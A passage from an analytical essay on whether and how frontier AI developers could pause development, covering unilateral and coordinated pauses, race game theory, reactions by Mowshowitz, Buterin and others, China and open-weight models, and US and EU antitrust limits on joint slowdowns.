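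How rivals could join depends on what the pause freezes. *ai breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable ai pause*, a LessWrong post, lists several possibilities, including freezing every company where it stands and letting those behind catch up with the leader. Going by the Artificial Analysis index of October 2026, freezing every company would have kept Google eight points behind Anthropic throughout the pause, so Google would have little reason to accept it. Letting rivals catch up would require a large sacrifice from the leader, which would have to stand still after being the first to stop. A maximum size for training runs would apply the same limit to every company, but it would favour those with the most efficient methods.

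Promising to stop on a vague condition is worse than either stopping first or stopping only if others do, because a company can always say that nobody has met the condition. Gary Marcus makes this charge against Anthropic's June 2026 essay in *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*. He reads the essay's references to the "least cautious actors" as a justification for rushing ahead, and thinks the company wants people to talk about an option it is unlikely ever to take. One holdout anywhere would be enough to keep the company racing, as with the pause Hassabis was asked about at Davos.

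Someone also has to judge when a pause should start and end. In *Anthropic’s call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Hahn observes that Anthropic acknowledged in the June essay that a pause needs a starting condition, an ending condition and a judge to be credible, but did not propose any of the three. Irving's company can settle all three without a deal with its rivals, and a pause without an agreement carries little antitrust risk, according to the legal site Lawfare. But rivals then have no say in the terms and may not trust them. If companies used the same test to trigger a pause, as *Coordinated Pausing* suggests, they would at least know when to start.

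Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, is baffled by the fear that a pause might never end. She compares it to a person on fire refusing to be put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters think, people will not forget about it. Her argument is convincing for a society but less reassuring for a single company, which could run out of money long before society changed its mind. A company that pauses alone therefore needs an end date more than a government does.

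A lone developer's pause could also end too soon. If the developer stops for a month, sees no response and restarts, its board may be much less willing to try again when the danger is greater. Rivals may also learn that they can keep going until the pause ends. A company would probably do better to pause when others already have reasons to stop, such as in the weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

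### Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin reply

Mowshowitz accepts more of Alexander's case than the tone of his reply suggests. He agrees that a global pause is the best outcome but unlikely, and that much of the hope for survival lies in doing Plan C well. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also agrees that Plan C would suffer if every careful company and employee stopped.

But Mowshowitz thinks Alexander moves too quickly from what happens if everyone stops to what happens if someone does. If one researcher resigns or one company pauses for a while, the careful side still has most of its people and its lead, and the public may become more worried. He expects moderate versions of stopping to help even Plan C on balance, although he is unsure. He also disputes that there is any consensus for SURA, and considers the full version rare.

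The two also disagree about the morality. Mowshowitz thinks anyone who helps build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason, and he rejects the excuse that someone else would build it anyway. Alexander had compared such work with using frontier models, which also supports the companies that make them. Mowshowitz was appalled by the comparison, because one person's subscription contributes so little.

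Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum and had admired Alexander since he was a teenager, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Vitalik, 2026) that Plan C betrays the ideas he admired. Alexander used to urge people to follow rules that would make the world better if everybody followed them, and to prefer methods that work better for people who are right, such as honest argument. Buterin thinks "we are the good guys, so we should get there first" fails that test because anyone can say it. He finds Plan C much more thoughtful than the boasts of some technology entrepreneurs, but "functionally" almost the same. He attributes the change to a shift in the Bay Area from large coalitions to small ones.

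This objection is practical as well as moral. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI each consider themselves the careful company. Each then tries to get ahead of the other and treats the other's progress as a reason to speed up. Yet they are supposed to stop together later, when the prize is largest and they have spent years trying to beat each other.

*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Ben Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply on X. He repeated that his first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepted that the companies might fail to arrange one, but rejected the idea that people should then pressure the better side to "unilaterally surrender". He would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting on the grounds that war is evil, or ask one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

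Pace, who helps run LessWrong, answered with analogies of his own. In one, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a militia plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. A government that stopped the cartels would be very unlikely to reward the militia. In another, a safety company starts building a doomsday device because a competitor is building one and its own people are more careful.

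The analogies differ because a Ukrainian victory does not endanger humanity, whereas in Pace's last example either company's success might kill everyone. So the dispute depends on how much safer the careful company is. In an exchange that Mowshowitz reprints, Alexander put the chance of success at over 90 per cent for a really good version of Plan C, though he expects reality to go less well. Oliver Habryka found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

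Suppose a careful developer has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a careless one 40 per cent, and that whoever keeps going will build superintelligence. If the careful developer is ahead and stops, the danger rises from 10 to 40 per cent unless others stop too. Stopping therefore reduces the danger only if it has more than a 75 per cent chance of causing a general halt. If the careful developer's own risk is 30 per cent, that threshold falls to 25 per cent. If its own risk is 10 per cent but it would win the race only half the time, the threshold is 37.5 per cent. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless for everybody should therefore find a lone stop attractive, while someone as optimistic as Alexander should not, and they can disagree without either having made a mistake about game theory.

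These figures also depend on the assumption that the careful company has to be ahead to do any good, which Amodei does not quite believe. As thezvi points out, he admits that a company can lead others towards better practices from second or joint first place. If so, Anthropic would keep some influence even if it lost first place by pausing.

### Resignation as a signal

Employees can stop alone even when their company will not. In *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*, Kim describes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked on pretraining at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, before his stock options vested and about ten weeks before the company's shares began trading. He wrote on X that the two companies were "gambling with our lives", and his posts drew more than 100 million views.

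Leaving money behind made his warning a costly signal, and it is hard to see what he could have been advertising.

In *The Curve Bends You*, Zvi credits Coxon and the Hugging Face attack, among other events, with alarming lab staff and alerting the public and Washington. He was reporting on the mood at a conference of people already interested in AI, and he did not separate Coxon's influence from that of the attack.

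A resignation shows how dangerous an insider thinks AI is, but OpenAI cannot learn from it, or from a signature on the extinction statement, whether Anthropic will hold back. A resignation may even make restraint slightly less likely, since the company has lost someone who would have argued for it. Not every departure is a warning, either. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* reports that Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind at around this time to work on broader questions about AI and its governance. Rivals could not infer from this that Google would slow down.

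The demand that Alexander describes applies to alignment researchers as much as to those who make models more capable. A pretraining researcher's departure slows the company's progress a little, but if an alignment researcher leaves, the company may reach the same capabilities just as soon with less idea of how to control them. Alexander's worry is much stronger for alignment researchers, because Plan C needs good alignment teams inside the leading companies.

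### What rivals should know about each other

A pause is easier to join if companies can see what their rivals are doing. But Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) that some kinds of knowledge can make a race more dangerous.

In one model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of ability and chooses how many precautions to take, from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus precautions wins. The winner's level of precautions is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a safe win is worth 1 to the winner. The value of a rival's safe win depends on the enmity between the teams. If enmity is total, each team considers a rival's safe win no better than a disaster.

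For two such teams with total enmity, whose abilities are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the model implies these results.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, including its own | 0% |
| Its own ability only | 33% |
| Both abilities | 42% |

A team that knows nothing about either team's ability gains too little from cutting precautions to justify the risk, but one that knows its own ability is low cuts them to stay in contention. If both abilities are known and the leader is ahead by just 0.2, the other team can catch up by dropping all its precautions. To be sure of winning, the leader must then limit its own precautions to 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

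Lower enmity makes disaster much less likely. If a rival's safe victory is worth 0.75 to each team instead of 0, the same leader can take precautions of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent. This gives some support to Alexander's second choice, a pause among companies that would not mind too much if one of the others won. It also supports Buterin, since treating rivals as enemies makes the race so dangerous.

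The result about knowledge is compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that firms can sustain a slower pace only if they detect cheating quickly, because the two models concern different facts. Companies need to know whether a rival has kept its promise, but it may be better if they do not know exactly how far ahead it is. An embedded evaluator could report that OpenAI had stayed within an agreed limit without revealing how good its next model was. Regular figures on the perplexity of OpenAI's models could show a rival that it was slightly behind and might catch up by cutting corners.

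In Armstrong and his colleagues' model, teams cannot pause, talk or make promises, and they race only once. The model therefore shows how a close race can become reckless, but not whether a pause would hold.

### Rivals who will not join

All these plans have trouble with developers who ignore the call. In Armstrong's model, more competitors make disaster more likely. The chance of disaster in the example rises from zero with two teams to 60 per cent with five when no team knows any team's ability, including its own. Each team is less likely to win, so it loses less expected profit by taking a risk and gains more by getting ahead. A start-up founded during a pause would therefore be a problem even if it never caught up, because the others might worry that it could.

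Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are harder still to include in a pause. A developer can stop training new ones but cannot recall those it has released, and other people can keep improving them. Many of the best open-weight models come from China. American companies complain that some Chinese developers use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Buterin sympathises with these developers and finds it hard to take the label "distillation attackers" seriously. He thinks that if AI is going to be as important as industrialisation was, it is natural to want all of humanity to share it.

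If Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, a pause by the leading American developers would slow them too, since they would soon have no better models to learn from. But they would still have their own research and everything the Americans had already released. So the gap would probably close during a pause, but more slowly than if the Chinese developers did not depend on the American ones.

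The American lead over China probably leaves more room for a pause than the gaps between American companies do. Amodei thinks that lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. If it is that long, a six-week pause by all the American developers would use up about an eighth to a quarter of it.

Even Zvi Mowshowitz, who wants superintelligence stopped, sees an argument for keeping the lead. In early December 2026, eight large companies and the US government urged a rapid move to stronger encryption after recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Mowshowitz warned in his newsletter *AI #197* that new capabilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. A company with exclusive access to a dangerous ability can warn people and give them time to prepare, but only until anyone can download a model with that ability.

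Amodei's plan lists agreement among the democracies before any coordination with China. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, gives China a much more central role. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls a joint regime with China for regulating AI the "linchpin" of the group's plan. In the group's scenario, the US government realises that it has no control over the situation while the race continues.

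One argument for an American pause before any such deal is that it would show the Americans are serious. Chinese officials have some reason to suspect that talk of safety is meant to hold China back, as the *Global Times* said of Amodei's first essay. That suspicion would be harder to sustain if American companies had stopped first. Amodei's order of steps offers no such evidence, since the democracies would agree on rules among themselves while staying ahead. The weakness of an early pause is that China might take the advantage without pausing in return. A short pause with an end date, of the kind Irving describes, would limit the loss.

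Supporters of a deal with China often find that people mistake it for a proposal that America pause alone. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* satirises this in a dialogue where one speaker keeps proposing a mutual, enforceable pause and the other keeps replying that America cannot stop alone. The supporter argues that China has a stronger incentive to pause than America because China is losing. That is plausible if China expects to stay behind. But a country that hopes to catch up might prefer to do so before it signs, and in the experiment on falling behind, the players who trailed took more risks.

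In October 2026, about two dozen researchers proposed a way to make a pause depend less on everyone's willingness to hold back. They would stop production of chips that can train frontier models and allow only chips that run approved ones. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the group argue that a cheat would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world that they were doing something else. The supply chain is also narrow, because only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Each machine fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

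This plan would cover a start-up or a defiant developer that no essay could persuade, but governments would have to impose it. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* notes that the US and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. Chips already in data centres could also train new models until their owners phased them out, so for the first few years the plan would need much of the same trust between rivals as a voluntary pause.

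## What competition law allows rival companies to agree

Companies that all want to slow down may break the law if they agree to do it together. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in a federal court in California. They claim the companies made an illegal deal to slow AI development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

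The plaintiffs complain that the companies took a "shortcut" by agreeing to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object if a company slows down by itself. American competition law (antitrust law) makes roughly the same distinction between acting alone and agreeing with rivals.

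### Agreements to limit output

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any business contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. In most cases they use the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harm.

Courts are much stricter about a few kinds of agreement between competitors. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists fixing prices, dividing up markets and limiting output. These are usually illegal per se, meaning that a plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement existed. If two bakeries each agree to sell no more than 500 loaves a day, they can't defend themselves by showing that bread stayed cheap.

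A joint pause looks a lot like an agreement to limit output, since competitors would be promising each other not to make or sell something. Which of the two tests a court applied would probably decide the case. Courts have sometimes declined to apply the per se rule to arrangements they have little experience with, or to industries that could not offer their product without some shared restraint. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on the rules of the game. AI developers could reasonably argue that a pause is unfamiliar to courts, but they can sell models without one.

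Companies that lost an antitrust case could owe customers three times what the customers lost, so a delay that cost subscribers $1 billion could cost the companies $3 billion. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal government approves of the pause.

This liability could change the developers' game. In the stag hunt described earlier, joint restraint is worth 8 to each developer, and the threshold for holding back is two thirds. Damages depend on what customers lose, so they would arise mainly when both developers hold back. If the expected legal cost of joint restraint is 1, each developer gets 7 instead of 8, and the threshold rises to 80 per cent. If the cost is 3, joint restraint gives each developer 5, while racing when the rival holds back gives 6. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, so trusting the rival to hold back no longer gives a developer a reason to do the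 same.

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit technical development. It also covers "concerted practices", in which companies coordinate without a formal deal. An agreement can be exempt if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. A narrow safety pause might qualify, but its defenders would have to persuade the authorities that slowing a technology promotes technical or economic progress.

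Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars after they worked together on technology to reduce emissions. The fine was for agreeing not to clean exhaust gases any better than the law required, not for the joint research. The case shows that companies can break EU law by agreeing on how far to develop a technology, though it is not a close match for an AI pause, which would aim to make products safer. The EU's competition chief also appears unlikely to welcome a joint slowdown, judging by the headline of Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

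### Why safety is not a ready defence

In the leading American case on safety, the government sued the National Society of Professional Engineers for barring its members from competing on price for jobs. The society argued that low bids would lead to bad engineering and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence, calling it a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act's basic policy.

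The Court's reasoning is a problem for AI developers because they would be making nearly the same argument, that competition makes them careless. Felstead (2026) writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court might refuse to count safety in a pause's favour even under the rule of reason. Congress decided that competition is good for the public, and judges are reluctant to make an exception for one industry.

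Felstead thinks a court might still be more lenient toward a monitored pause triggered by a failed safety test, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, goes further. According to Clubic, he thinks that agreements preventing a catastrophe increase output and that the law protects restraints that serve a legitimate joint project.

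Lawrence's argument is better than the engineers', because a disaster that ended the industry would also end competition in it. But a judge would have to accept the companies' forecast of such a disaster, even though experts dispute it and the companies released new flagship models in November.

How the companies describe their plans could also matter. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks they hurt their own position by talking about slowing down, when they could have talked about developing safety procedures together, with later releases as a side effect. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* similarly favors joint investment in safety research, with each company deciding its own timetable. This is probably sound legal advice, but a company that keeps full control of its timetable gives its rivals no assurance about when it will train its next model.

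### From a public call to a private deal

The table orders five acts roughly from the least to the most risky under American law.

| Act | Example | Risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent decision to slow down** | Anthropic's training delay in November 2026 | Very low | There is no agreement |
| **Public call** | Amodei's September essay | Low | It may count as an invitation if it proposes terms |
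| **Shared safety standard** | A common test for hacking ability | Low to high | It depends on whether the standard limits output |
| **Conditional public promise** | "We will pause if you do" | Uncertain | A rival's matching promise may complete an agreement |
| **Private agreement on dates or training size** | A secret limit on computing power | Very high | It is close to an ordinary cartel |

A company may follow a public call as long as it decides to on its own. Courts have held that rivals do not conspire merely by watching each other and behaving alike. If Google read Amodei's essay and postponed a training run because its own staff found the argument convincing, it would be fairly safe. If its executives had first telephoned Anthropic to ask how long the delay should be, a court would be much more likely to see the postponement as collusion.

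Some shared standards carry more legal risk than others. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes exchanging information about threats and weaknesses in models, which resembles lawful cooperation on cybersecurity, from discussing capabilities, release dates or spending on training. A common method for measuring whether a model can hack a bank is relatively safe. Rivals would take more risk by agreeing to stop at OpenAI's proposed thresholds or by making Anthropic's 14-day wait a joint rule.

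In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing" with a safer rival that is close to AGI, and to assist it. Felstead notes that stopping could be OpenAI's decision alone. But the rival would have to accept the assistance, and OpenAI's decision would then become an agreement between the two companies to take one competitor out of the market.

The previous section suggested matching public promises that take effect only if every listed company publishes one by a deadline. Legally, this might be one of the worst designs, because a plaintiff could use the promises to show a court who had agreed, to what, and when. Felstead argues more generally that the features that make a pause effective, namely commitment, notification, verification and penalties for cheating, would also prove that an agreement exists.

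### When an announcement becomes an invitation

An invitation that nobody accepts does not break section 1, because there is no agreement. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair methods of competition" under a separate law, and it has used that power against companies that merely invited a rival to collude.

An invitation to collude can be public. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, one of two American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, of using a conference call with stock analysts to propose a truce in a price war. Its chief executive had explained what Valassis would charge if its rival stopped pursuing Valassis's customers, and said the price war would resume if the rival didn't. The rival could easily find out what he had said, and the analysts hardly needed that much detail. Valassis settled the case.

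Amodei's September essay is much less specific. He named no training date or size limit, had reasons for addressing the public, and said some of the coordination he wanted would need the government. A statement that Anthropic would wait until March to start training if OpenAI did too, but would otherwise start in January, would be much closer to what Valassis did. Details like these make a speech useful as a focal point, but they also increase the legal risk.

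Subscribers can't sue under the law the FTC used against Valassis, so they have to prove an actual agreement. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the same-day replies from Altman, Musk and Hassabis as acceptance. Huamani reports that they also cite the employees' July letter as an early stage of the coordination.

The evidence made public so far looks thin, since none of the replies specified a training run or release that a company would delay. The subscribers also have to show that they lost something. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a separate case in which a federal judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's deals had held back innovation in search, because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. The AI subscribers could face the same problem, since developers kept releasing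 new models.

Even a weak lawsuit can discourage companies from cooperating, because the plaintiff's lawyers can ask to see internal messages. A general counsel who expects such requests may advise executives not to discuss the pace of AI development with rivals at all.

### How coordinated pausing would work

*Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes a detailed scheme for a joint pause. According to Felstead, the scheme has five steps.

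1. Developers or outside assessors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also stops developing and deploying similar models, and does not publish related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the capability and put safety measures in place.
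5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety conditions.

Suppose developer A finds that its new model can hack into banks without help. A stops and tells B and C. B is training a model with much the same abilities, so it stops too, while C carries on because its models are far weaker. A and B might restart once their models refuse to carry out such attacks in, say, 999 of 1,000 attempts.

The scheme should make it easier for A to admit the failure, since its closest rival has to stop as well. But it could also tempt a developer that is behind to halt the leaders. If C's carelessly built model fails a test and the leaders' models count as similar, C can stop companies that may have better safeguards. Much therefore depends on who decides which models are similar.

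Alaga and Schuett describe four versions. The table sets Felstead's assessment of the legal risk beside how well each could be enforced.

| Version | Why a company would pause | Antitrust risk | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary pausing** | Public pressure | Low | Weak, because a company can ignore its critics |
| **Pausing agreement** | A contract with the other developers | High, possibly illegal per se | Strong on paper, but courts do not enforce illegal promises |
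| **Mutual auditor** | A contract with an auditor that all of them use | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still considerable | The auditor can detect failures, but its contracts may be illegal too |
| **Legal requirement** | A law or regulation | None for obeying it | Strong, but only where the law applies |

The mutual auditor is the most interesting compromise. Developers sign no agreements with each other, and a test with fixed pass marks leaves little room for collusion. But if one company fails the test, another company still has to stop its work.

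Two recent cases suggest how uncertain the result would be. Atlantic City casino hotels had each given private data on prices and occupancy to the same software company, which recommended room rates. In July 2026 a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit against them to proceed. A year earlier, the appeals court that covers California had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Las Vegas hotels, although the allegations differed.

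An AI auditor would therefore be legally safer if it told rivals only that they had to pause, without revealing training schedules or results. The same caution applies to embedded evaluators who might report to one company on another.

A legal requirement removes the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys the law is not conspiring with anyone. The speed limit Amodei wants Congress to impose would work this way, but the restraint would no longer be voluntary, and the limit would not bind a developer in China.

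### The argument over a waiver

According to The Indian Express, Amodei wrote in September that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". He suggested that the government could mediate or issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin.

Altman and Amodei may not disagree as much as it seems. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, those talks appeared to concern safety cooperation rather than a wider agreement to slow down. Altman can therefore be right about safety talks and Amodei about joint limits on the rate of progress.

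The request for a waiver drew criticism. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. David Sacks called the request a pretext for building a cartel. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, a smaller competitor, objected to a few companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver", according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. In October, Hanley and Rao (2026) dismissed the request as a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and proposed their own way to structure safety talks.

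The scope of the exemption the companies want is also unclear. Amodei publicly asked for a narrow waiver covering conversations, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. The critics' suspicion is more reasonable if the companies want the broad exemption.

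Officials were more open to giving guidance. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". A company can also ask the department for a business review, in which officials give their view of a specific plan before it starts. Woodward alluded to a 2014 statement in which the department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. That statement is a good template for warning rivals about a dangerous model, but it does not cover agreements to stop building one.

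In December 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission and Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The old guidelines would not have helped a pause much. Under them, the agencies would not normally challenge companies with no more than 20 per cent of a market between them, or joint research that had at least three independent rivals, but a pause is useful only if nearly all the leading developers join.

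In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the views of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance. One thought the engineers' case arguably prevents officials from weighing safety against lost competition at all, and feared that companies would soon offer other social goals as excuses. Companies can learn from guidance what the agencies will do, but subscribers can still sue them.

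Only Congress can offer firmer protection. A 1993 law on joint research guarantees that courts judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss. But it excludes agreements that restrict output, so it probably doesn't cover a pause. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests amending the law to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and are open to review. These conditions would ease some of the fears about a cartel, though officials would still have to judge whether the danger was real.

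Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a narrower bill that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Bloomberg, citing one unnamed person, reported in September that it had become part of the annual defence bill. It would let companies warn each other about a dangerous model, but apparently not agree on a pause.

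*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill at the beginning of December. Democrats had won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January. Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. If the audit results were public, each company could learn what its rivals were doing without any agreement between them.
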